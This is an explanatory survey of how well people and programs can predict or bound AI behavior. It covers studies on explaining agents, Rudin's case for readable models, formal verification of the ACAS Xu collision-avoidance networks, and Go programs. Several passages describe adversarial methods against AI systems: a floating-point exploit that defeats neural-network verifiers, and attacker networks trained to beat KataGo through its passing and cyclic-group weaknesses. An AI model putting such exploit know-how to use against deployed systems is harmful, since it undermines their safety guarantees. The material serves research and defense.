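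The agent controlled a tank on a map with four objects and had to attack one of them each turn. It had learned by trial and error over 30,000 games. For each possible attack, its networks estimated the future points it would gain or lose in six categories, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The agent added the six estimates and chose the attack with the highest total. For example, if the estimates for attacking a fort are +100 for the fort and −60 for damage to friends, the total is 40. If the estimates for attacking a tank are +50 and −5, the total is 45, so the agent attacks the tank.

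One group of participants saw these estimates as bars. Another saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the map that most affected the estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants had at least eight minutes to predict the next attack. They saw any explanation only after answering, because the bars would have revealed the answer. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations of past moves help people predict the next one.

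They mostly did not, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. Accuracy depended on the situation:

- At four of the decision points, at least 75 percent of the people who saw no explanation were right, so the agent's choice was fairly obvious.
- At three others, where the agent did something that people found odd, every group scored 25 percent or less, no better than guessing among four objects. In one of these cases, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere when it could have defended a friend, and 77 percent of participants got it wrong.
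- At three more, the people who saw both explanations did worst and the people who saw none did best. One of the latter correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both explanations tried to take account of everything they had seen.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked, and only those who had seen both explanations did significantly better than those who had seen none. The bars also helped a few people notice that the agent's estimates wrongly included penalties for attacking friends, which it would almost never incur in practice. All eight people who pointed this out had seen the bars. So people who could describe the agent well were not reliably better at predicting its next move.

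*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. Participants watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations from the paper's method, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high as in the three comparison conditions, one of which gave no explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would then be right between 80 and about 95 percent of the time. The method's explanations worked about as well as those written by human experts.

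The timing probably explains part of the contrast, because these participants read about the agent's current behavior just before predicting what it would do next. An explanation can also reveal the answer participants are asked to predict. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that tests of this kind cannot use explanations that include the next action, even though some users would want to know it.

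*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether five methods of explaining models that classify text and tables of data helped people predict the models' behavior. Only two clearly did, each in one kind of test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not show which ones would be useful.

### Complex models that people predict well

People may predict a model well without reading anything about it if it does something they already understand. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large language model that decides whether a post is about politics. The model has hundreds of billions of parameters, yet most people could guess its answers.

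Popowski and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts that one algorithm had ranked, with no information about how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. The researchers expected people to succeed only if they knew the concept behind the algorithm, could think of it as a single idea, and applied it in the same way as the algorithm. Accuracy was highest for algorithms that met all three conditions, including some that used language models. For algorithms that failed any of them, including some that only counted words, accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

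A word-counting rule is very easy to read, and someone who had its text could predict every ranking, but these participants saw only the rankings. Their results show that a simple rule can be hard to recognize from its behavior, and that people can often predict a complicated model when it ranks posts as they would.

Language models can also explain their answers, so researchers have tested whether these explanations make the next answer easier to predict. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to an altered version of the question, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?". Participants did this with and without the model's explanation of its first answer, for 50 questions with seven variants each. The explanations improved people's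 predictions. They also helped other language models that did the same task, raising a weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

The benefit of explanations seems to depend on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarize news, but left much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined cases in which a model had behaved oddly or made a mistake. Five language models, from a small one to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, tried to predict what the model would do if its instructions changed, and its explanations didn't improve their predictions. Training the model to explain itself better helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones,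 because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

Using language models as the predictors is cheaper than recruiting people, but the results are harder to interpret. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found that such predictors can bypass the explanations, so a high score may show only that one language model is good at predicting what another will do.

### Rudin's case for readable models

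Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, rather than try to explain opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users cannot tell which ones. It may also match the outputs by using different factors. For example, an imitation of a program that predicts arrests could rely on race, although the program uses only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

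Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Where the data consist of meaningful categories, such as age or the number of earlier offenses, complex and simple methods usually perform about equally well. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, this short list was about as accurate:

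1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program found this list by minimizing the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Anyone who reads the list can see that a 22-year-old with three earlier offenses gets a different prediction from a 24-year-old with the same record, and can object to it. A judge can also see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it. Short lists also need fewer entries, so there are fewer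 chances for clerical mistakes. If 1 percent of entries contain an error, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one.

Rudin proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate a readable alternative is.

The experiments support Rudin on short rules. The list above has four lines, within the range that Lage and colleagues' participants handled accurately, and people predicted the output of the two-input apartment formula best when they could see the formula. Rudin cites evidence that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, and the results for eight visible coefficients suggest that the advantage of seeing the formula can disappear at about that point.

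The experiments support the argument less well on catching errors. The two-input formula is the kind of model Rudin recommends, but showing it to people made them less likely to notice when it was badly wrong. The same study also supports Rudin in one way. The researchers found the apartments that would fool the model by looking at its coefficients and seeing that it gave too much weight to bathrooms, and they say this would have been much harder with an opaque model. Lage and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, in which researchers inspected a pneumonia model and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients had done better only because doctors treated them more aggressively.

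Reading a rule can help people who check it in advance more than people who use it case by case. A court or hospital that adopts a readable model would still need a way to warn users about unusual cases.

### Long runs and expert readers

In all these experiments, people predicted one output at a time. In the strategy game, participants learned what the agent had done at each of the 14 decision points before predicting its next move, so an early mistake did not affect later predictions. Forecasting a whole run is much harder, because the chance of a mistake grows with every step.

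*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* suggests asking people to predict an agent's next several actions or its goal. For runs of hundreds or thousands of actions, the next action is too small a unit and the final goal too large, so the paper also discusses subgoals. A learned agent has no written list of subgoals, and the paper identifies no objective way to determine its true subgoal at a given moment. Hierarchical planners and BDI agents do have such a list, so researchers could ask people who have read the plans to predict the next subgoal, but none of these experiments did so.

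The participants were also mostly laypeople who spent minutes or a couple of hours on the task. Lage and colleagues think they had to exclude so many participants because they designed the rules for expert users, and they leave open whether online volunteers can stand in for experts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that data scientists or domain specialists might give different results. An engineer who has maintained a method library for years may foresee far more than these participants could, or may be too sure of a mistaken understanding of how it works.

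## A collision-avoidance network whose behavior can be bounded

A person can at least try to read a method library or a list of four rules. One prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, consists of 45 neural networks, and nobody can follow how they reach a decision. Engineers have still proved that the networks never make certain mistakes, even in untested situations. Other engineers, however, have shown that an aircraft following the networks' advice can collide with another.

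### From a table of scores to 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises one aircraft, the *ownship*, about another, the *intruder*. Every second it issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are a weak turn of 1.5 degrees a second or a strong turn of 3 degrees a second, to the left or the right.

The designers used a program to work out when the system should advise a turn, instead of writing the rules themselves. They modeled two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which specifies how likely each next situation is after each advisory. They assigned a high penalty to near collisions and a low one to disruptive alerts. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1,000. Turning has a penalty of 1 and leaves a 1 percent chance of a collision, while flying straight has no immediate penalty and leaves a 3 percent chance. The expected penalties are 11 and 30, so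 the system should advise a turn. But the chance of a collision also depends on the advice in the following seconds, so the program starts with the last moments of an encounter and works backward, reusing the scores it has already computed. This method is called *dynamic programming*.

It produces a table with a row for each situation and a score for each advisory. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the intruder, the intruder's heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping rows where the scores changed smoothly left 120 million rows and 600 million scores, which took up just over 2 gigabytes.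 That was still too much for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. The usual training method, which minimizes the squared error in the scores, preserved only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn advisories, because the best and second-best scores are often so close that a small error can swap them. When the team added a penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better, the share rose to between 90 and 94 percent. The network's advice differed from the table's in about 2 percent of the rows, and the network took up only 2.4 megabytes.

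It also took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The team solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network needs only the other five quantities as inputs. In 10 million simulated encounters with imperfect sensors, the table led to 1.47 near collisions per 10,000 encounters. The first set of small networks led to 1.85, but after two changes to the training the rate fell to 1.45. The final networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1 percent of encounters, compared with 2.7 percent for the table.

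The networks that other researchers later checked are slightly larger, with 300 units and 13,000 weights each. At ten seconds per multiplication, working out one advisory by hand would take 36 hours, and the aircraft needs a new one every second.

None of the network's five outputs is a climb or a turn of ten degrees per second, so it can never command either, just as an agent can't force a door if its method library contains no action for doing so. Showing that the network never picks the wrong one of the five requires a proof.

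### Units that are either off or linear

Each of the 300 units multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it outputs zero. Engineers call this a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. A unit is therefore always either off or linear, and in either state its output follows a simple equation.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used this fact to build a program that proves properties of such networks. The program searches a given range of inputs for one whose output breaks the property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for the whole range.

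A network that Katz and colleagues use as an illustration is small enough to check by hand. It has one input *x* and two units:

- A = max(0, *x*)
- B = max(0, −*x*)
- output = A + B

Suppose *x* is how many miles the intruder is to the right of the ownship's path, with negative numbers for the left. The output is then its sideways distance on either side. If the intruder is somewhere between 1 mile to the left and 2 miles to the right, can the output ever exceed 2? Each unit is on or off, so there are four cases:

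| A | B | Inputs for which this happens | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 2 | *x* | 2 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −*x* | 1 |
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within each case, everything is linear, so the simplex method, an old and fast procedure, can determine whether a violation exists. No case allows an output above 2, so the property holds for every position in the range, although nobody has tested them one by one.

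With 300 units there are 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Reluplex avoids most of the cases by putting off the choice between on and off. It gives each unit two values, one for the sum going in and one for the output, and lets them disagree for a while:

1. Find values that satisfy all the linear equations and ranges, ignoring the rule that connects each unit's two values.
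2. If a unit's two values break the rule, change one of them and repair the equations that this upsets.
3. If the same unit has needed five such repairs, split the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off.
4. Use each split to narrow the possible values of other units, since many of them can then be in only one state.
5. Stop when all the values agree, which gives a violation, or when every case ends in a contradiction, which proves the property.

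For example, the search can check whether the output of the two-unit network can reach 1.5. It starts with all values at 0, then sets the output to 1.5 and raises A's output to 1.5 to match. The sum going into A is still 0, which breaks the rule, so the search changes that sum to 1.5, which makes *x* 1.5 too. The sum going into B is now −1.5 and B's output is 0, as the rule requires. All the values are now consistent, so the output reaches 1.5 at *x* = 1.5, and the search never had to split.

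In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the state of all the others.

### What Reluplex proved

Earlier programs could handle networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. These networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score. The table shows seven of the ten properties, with the total time for the runs that finished.

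| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
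| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the next is the same or "clear of conflict" | Violated in 1 network | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other three properties, each for one network, and the slowest proof took 50 hours. The finished runs took about ten days in total.

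The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable. The networks were designed to strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. The engineers were wrong to expect otherwise. The last violation listed was a real error. The network's advice differed from the original lookup table's, as simulations had already suggested, and the team planned to retrain the network.

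Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could change the network's advice in five arbitrary situations. In three of them, no change of the sizes they tried could alter the advice. In the other two, changes of 0.05 on the network's scale could alter it, but changes of 0.025 could not.

These proofs bound the networks' competence for every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated range. They do not help a person predict the networks' advice in situations where the properties don't determine it.

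### Faster tools

Newer programs rely more on calculating bounds. For the two-unit network, the crudest bound adds the largest possible values of A and B, 2 and 1, and so shows only that the output is at most 3. The bound is loose because A and B cannot both reach their maximum at once.

A better method draws a straight line above each unit's curve. Over the range from −1 to 2, A never exceeds 2(*x* + 1)/3 and B never exceeds (2 − *x*)/3. The sum of the lines is (*x* + 4)/3, which reaches its maximum of 2 at *x* = 2. This proves the property without examining any cases. In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so the program divides the range into pieces and repeats the calculation for many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

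Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems that range from the ACAS Xu networks to an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. Its developers had added a way to discard parts of a range already shown to be safe, which more than halved the running time on one control problem.

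*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The ACAS Xu part has 186 questions, including those Reluplex could not answer, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all of them, proving 139 properties and finding violations of 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second in the whole competition. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that gives up if its bounds are too loose, answered 92.

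### Following the advice until the aircraft meet

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, and none is about collisions. A flight is a long series of decisions, and every turn changes the situation the network assesses next. Engineers call a check of single decisions *open-loop* and a check that includes the aircraft's movement *closed-loop*. Katz and colleagues knew that their proofs were open-loop and suggested combining them with a model of flight.

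In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) ran a closed-loop check under ideal conditions. In their model, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Each encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, the limit of the system's range.

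Bak and Tran made only one change to the system, which was to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. All situations that round to the same grid point get the same advice, so running the network once covers them all. Starting from every possible collision, they worked backward one second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the network would have given the advice that led there. If a path reached the edge of the system's range, the rounded system could cause a collision, so they replayed the encounter on the original system. If the original avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original.

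The search covered 1,267,200 groups of possible collisions and usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one encounter, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might have prevented this. In a second, more worrying encounter, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the ownship was already moving away from its path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction passed the point where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

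The proofs about single decisions are still correct, but a network that never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead can still steer its own aircraft into that position or turn it away too late.

Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system never causes a collision when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, whatever the intruder's speed within the allowed range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But the system is supposed to work from 100 feet a second upward, and the search found another collision at ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet a second. That collision also occurred with the original networks.

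Simulation would have made the network look safer. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at equal altitude under the same ideal conditions, about 17 in 1.5 million ended in a collision. Outcomes were therefore highly predictable, since an observer who always predicted "no collision" would be wrong about once in 88,000 encounters. But the simulations found no collisions with an ownship flying faster than 452 feet a second, while the backward search found an equal-altitude collision at 882. Designers also judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of near collisions, and that total can fall even if the system causes a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

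### Proofs for exact arithmetic

Most verification programs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after nearly every step. In the standard double-precision format, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could correctly prove that a network adding these two numbers never exceeds 0.3, even though the network would exceed it every time it ran.

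Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. They used networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, with a verifier meant to prove that no slight change to a given image alters its label. First they dimmed an image until the verifier could barely certify it. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label. Finally they added random changes of at most 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network gave the wrong label when run. Different software on ordinary and graphics processors rounds differently, so each version needed its own search.

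The attack requires an input very close to a boundary, which an aircraft's position would rarely produce. Jia and Rinard did not test ACAS Xu, but their objection still applies to Reluplex, which uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and recalculated when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee correct results. Jia and Rinard note that others have seen Reluplex occasionally give wrong answers.

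They recommend that verifiers include a safe allowance for rounding, and some tools do. PyRAT, one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu question in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by running the network instead of analyzing its equations, which works only if the aircraft's computer rounds the same way theirs does.

The competition's organizers have struggled with rounding too. Their earlier rules accepted violations slightly outside the stated range, so a tool that proved a property and a tool that reported a violation of it could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a reported violation has to lie exactly within the range. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge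 that no such rule can settle the closest cases.

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. On the ACAS Xu questions, three of the 13 tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid example of a violation. One of them did so 46 times because of a late bug. The organizers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Whether a table or a written rule would be as easy to check

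For single decisions, the verification effort repairs a problem that the designers created when they replaced the table with a network. In flight, the table-based system uses the row closest to the measured situation, so a program can check a property such as "never clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead" by going through 120 million rows. The result covers every situation except those where the system averages several rows because its sensor readings are uncertain. Reluplex needed days to check the same kind of property on the network.

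The designers gave up the table because it didn't fit on the aircraft. It wasn't readable either, since reading its 600 million scores at one per second would take 19 years. Nobody can follow the table or the networks, but a program can establish limits on what they advise. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which is why they could check it case by case.

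The table has less of an advantage over the network when the question is whether aircraft could collide. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier team that analyzed a table from the same family of systems, looking for situations in which a collision cannot happen. That analysis requires a model of how the aircraft move as well as the table.

A short written rule would be easier to check than the table or the networks because it has few cases, but it would be a different policy, and someone would have to show that it avoids collisions as often. Julian and colleagues tried something similar when they compressed the table into decision trees. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6 percent of rows, three times as often as a 2.4-megabyte network, and a 100-megabyte tree is too large to read. Judging by these trees, Rudin's rule that a readable model should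 replace an opaque one of equal performance would not have ruled out the network.

### Five inputs

The work on ACAS Xu has succeeded largely because each network has only five inputs. Dividing each input into 100 steps gives 10 billion combinations, which a computer can work through. An image of 32 by 32 colored pixels has 3,072 inputs, and dividing them the same way gives a number of combinations 6,145 digits long. Bak and Tran say their method can only work when the inputs are few, as they often are in control systems.

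The competition results also suggest that networks with fewer inputs are easier to verify, even when they are larger. On a set of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, the best tool in 2026 settled 80 percent of the questions. Another set of networks generates pictures of a car ahead from five inputs, the same number as the ACAS Xu networks have. The two best tools settled 20 of 21 questions about this set, although its largest network has 68 million weights, many more than the classifiers. The comparison isn't clean, because the tools had about ten times as long for each question about the second set.

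The behavior of a network with many inputs can also be bounded if only a few of them vary at a time. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about networks with 400 to 800 inputs that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. In the questions about small disturbances, only 2 to 16 of the inputs could change.

The inputs of ACAS Xu are also quantities that engineers already use. "The intruder is directly ahead" translates into a range of angles, so an engineer can state the property in one line and a program can check it. Nobody knows how to write "an aircraft is directly ahead" as ranges for the 3,072 brightness values of a photograph. Researchers therefore check much less for image classifiers, namely whether small changes to one picture can change its label.

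## Go programs whose wins are easier to foresee than their moves

Engineers could prove limits on the collision-avoidance networks because each network has only five inputs. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and nobody has a comparable proof for a strong Go program, so players have relied on the program's record instead. For years, that record was good enough to predict that the program would beat any human, even though few people could say where it would play next. Then, in 2022, researchers trained an adversarial program that amateurs could beat but that won nearly all its games against the strongest publicly available Go program.

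### How a Go program chooses a move

Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has an empty point next to it, and the opponent captures it by filling the last one. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A modern Go program has a neural network with two outputs, a *policy* that gives each legal move a probability and a *value* that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy on thousands of games between human experts and then had the program play against versions of itself. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, learns from games against itself.

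The program then refines the network's proposals with a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Players measure the amount of search in *visits*. On each visit, the search starts from the current position and keeps moving to the continuation with the highest score:

score = average value + α × policy × √(visits to all options) / (1 + visits to this option)

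The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The first favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favors moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the reply that is worst for the program.

Suppose α is 1 and there are two candidate moves. The network gives A a policy probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. After 100 visits, A has had 80 with an average value of 0.50, and B has had 20 with an average of 0.55. A scores 0.50 + 0.8 × 10/81, or about 0.60. B scores 0.55 + 0.2 × 10/21, or about 0.65, so the next visit goes to B. If B keeps looking better, it will overtake A in visits.

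When the search ends, the program picks its move at random, favoring moves with more visits. If it stopped after those 100 visits, it would play A four times in five. A setting called the temperature can raise that share to nearly 100 percent.

The KataGo network that the 2022 attackers studied uses about 33 billion arithmetic operations to assess one position, and a single move can take thousands of assessments, so nobody could follow the computation by hand.

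### The argument from Deep Blue

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) explains why such moves are hard to foresee, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argues that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue, by making whatever move they predicted it would make in their position. So a weaker player can't predict its moves exactly. The argument is often named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that authors cannot write characters much smarter than themselves.

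*Vingean uncertainty* points out that Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, and that people can predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G, at chess. Yudkowsky is a much weaker player than either, so he can only guess the best move he sees, and he would guess the same move for both men. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win.

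A player can be unpredictable without being strong. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. An observer might be as unsure of this player's next move as of a champion's, but would also be unsure of the result. To predict a win, the observer needs to know how the player chooses its moves, or at least how well it has done before.

### Where the argument overreaches

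The argument applies only to games complex enough that the observer cannot play perfectly. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives tic-tac-toe as an exception. A child who has learned the game can play as well as any machine and can narrow the machine's next move to the few that don't lose.

The argument that anyone who can predict a program's every move can play as well as it does also assumes an observer without a computer. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, says that people who write a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". Someone who has the same program, settings and random seed can reproduce every move, given the opponent's moves and a fixed number of search visits. That observer could also play as well as the program by copying its moves. So the argument still holds, but only as a claim that predicting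 every move takes as much computation as playing that well.

An observer can foresee nearly all of a strong program's moves and still be a much weaker player. Suppose the observer predicts each move with 95 percent accuracy and the program makes 110 moves in a game. An observer who played the predicted moves would differ from the program five or six times, and a single bad move can lose the game.

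### Turning "will probably win" into a number

Chess and Go players usually forecast results with ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

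| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Draws are rare in Go because the second player usually gets a bonus that includes half a point, so the expected score is effectively the chance of winning. If the ratings are right, an observer can forecast a 91 percent chance of winning without an opinion about any move, and that forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent.

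The formula can also be used to estimate ratings from results. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses it to estimate KataGo's strength. Without search, the paper's version of KataGo won 27 of 3,200 games against an older version that used 1,600 visits, which implies a gap of more than 800 points. From a chain of such comparisons, the paper estimates that KataGo without search is rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional, and that KataGo with 512 visits is rated about 4,500. The best human was rated 3,845 at the time, so the formula predicts that KataGo with 512 visits would win about 98 percent of its games against that player.

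Wang and colleagues' argument begins with another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. They took this to mean that it would beat the best human at least 90 percent of the time, but noted that 20 wins out of 20 are also consistent with a rate of 83 percent. They also had to assume that playing strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This doesn't hold in rock-paper-scissors, for example, so no rating could rank the three moves.

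### Move 37

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 shows how much easier it can be to predict a Go program's wins than its moves. Lee had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game, and Google Arts & Culture quotes a remark that no experienced human would have played it. AlphaGo had calculated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a player would choose that move. Lee spent 15 minutes considering his reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017). He said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind.

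An expert who predicted AlphaGo's move from everything people knew about good Go would have been wrong, but someone who bet on AlphaGo to win the match would have won the bet, since it won 4–1.

But a bet on AlphaGo would have failed in game 4. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) had written *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, about a program whose games look even to human players until the machine wins. He later added a note that the way AlphaGo lost game 4 had at least partly invalidated the piece. The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 240 points higher will lose one game in five, as AlphaGo did, but nobody knew the size of the gap beforehand. Lee admitted that he had underestimated AlphaGo, and Fortune (2016) reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, hoped the loss would help the team identify the program's weaknesses.

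### Training a player to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched for weaknesses, though there were reasons to expect few. A program that trains against itself always faces an opponent that tries to beat it, and mathematicians have proved that idealized forms of such training lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

The team trained a second, smaller network, the attacker, from random weights to beat KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. KataGo stayed frozen during training, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. In its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained attacker would never win against KataGo, it first played early, weak versions. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to one with more search.

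The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent, and it passed. The attacker then passed too, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, territory containing enemy stones did not count. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo was immune when it searched with 32 or more visits.

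The team then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost every game. But in some positions the right move is to pass, because whoever plays first in a certain corner loses stones there. The rule forced KataGo to play in these positions, and another attacker learned to steer games into them.

### The cyclic weakness

Training against the repaired program produced the attacker that made the work famous. It places a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around them, and then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and either connect the ring to safety or capture some of the stones around it. KataGo usually does neither until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value output gives KataGo more than a 99 percent chance of winning, and this estimate often drops sharply only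 one move before the capture.

More search helped, but did not remove the weakness. These are the results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At the last setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

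The attacker beats KataGo but otherwise plays badly, and human amateurs beat it. By the Elo formula, its 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo puts it about 620 points above KataGo and more than 1,200 above the best human, so an amateur should beat it less than once in a thousand games. The formula assumes that playing strength is transitive, which held well enough among professionals and ordinary programs but fails here.

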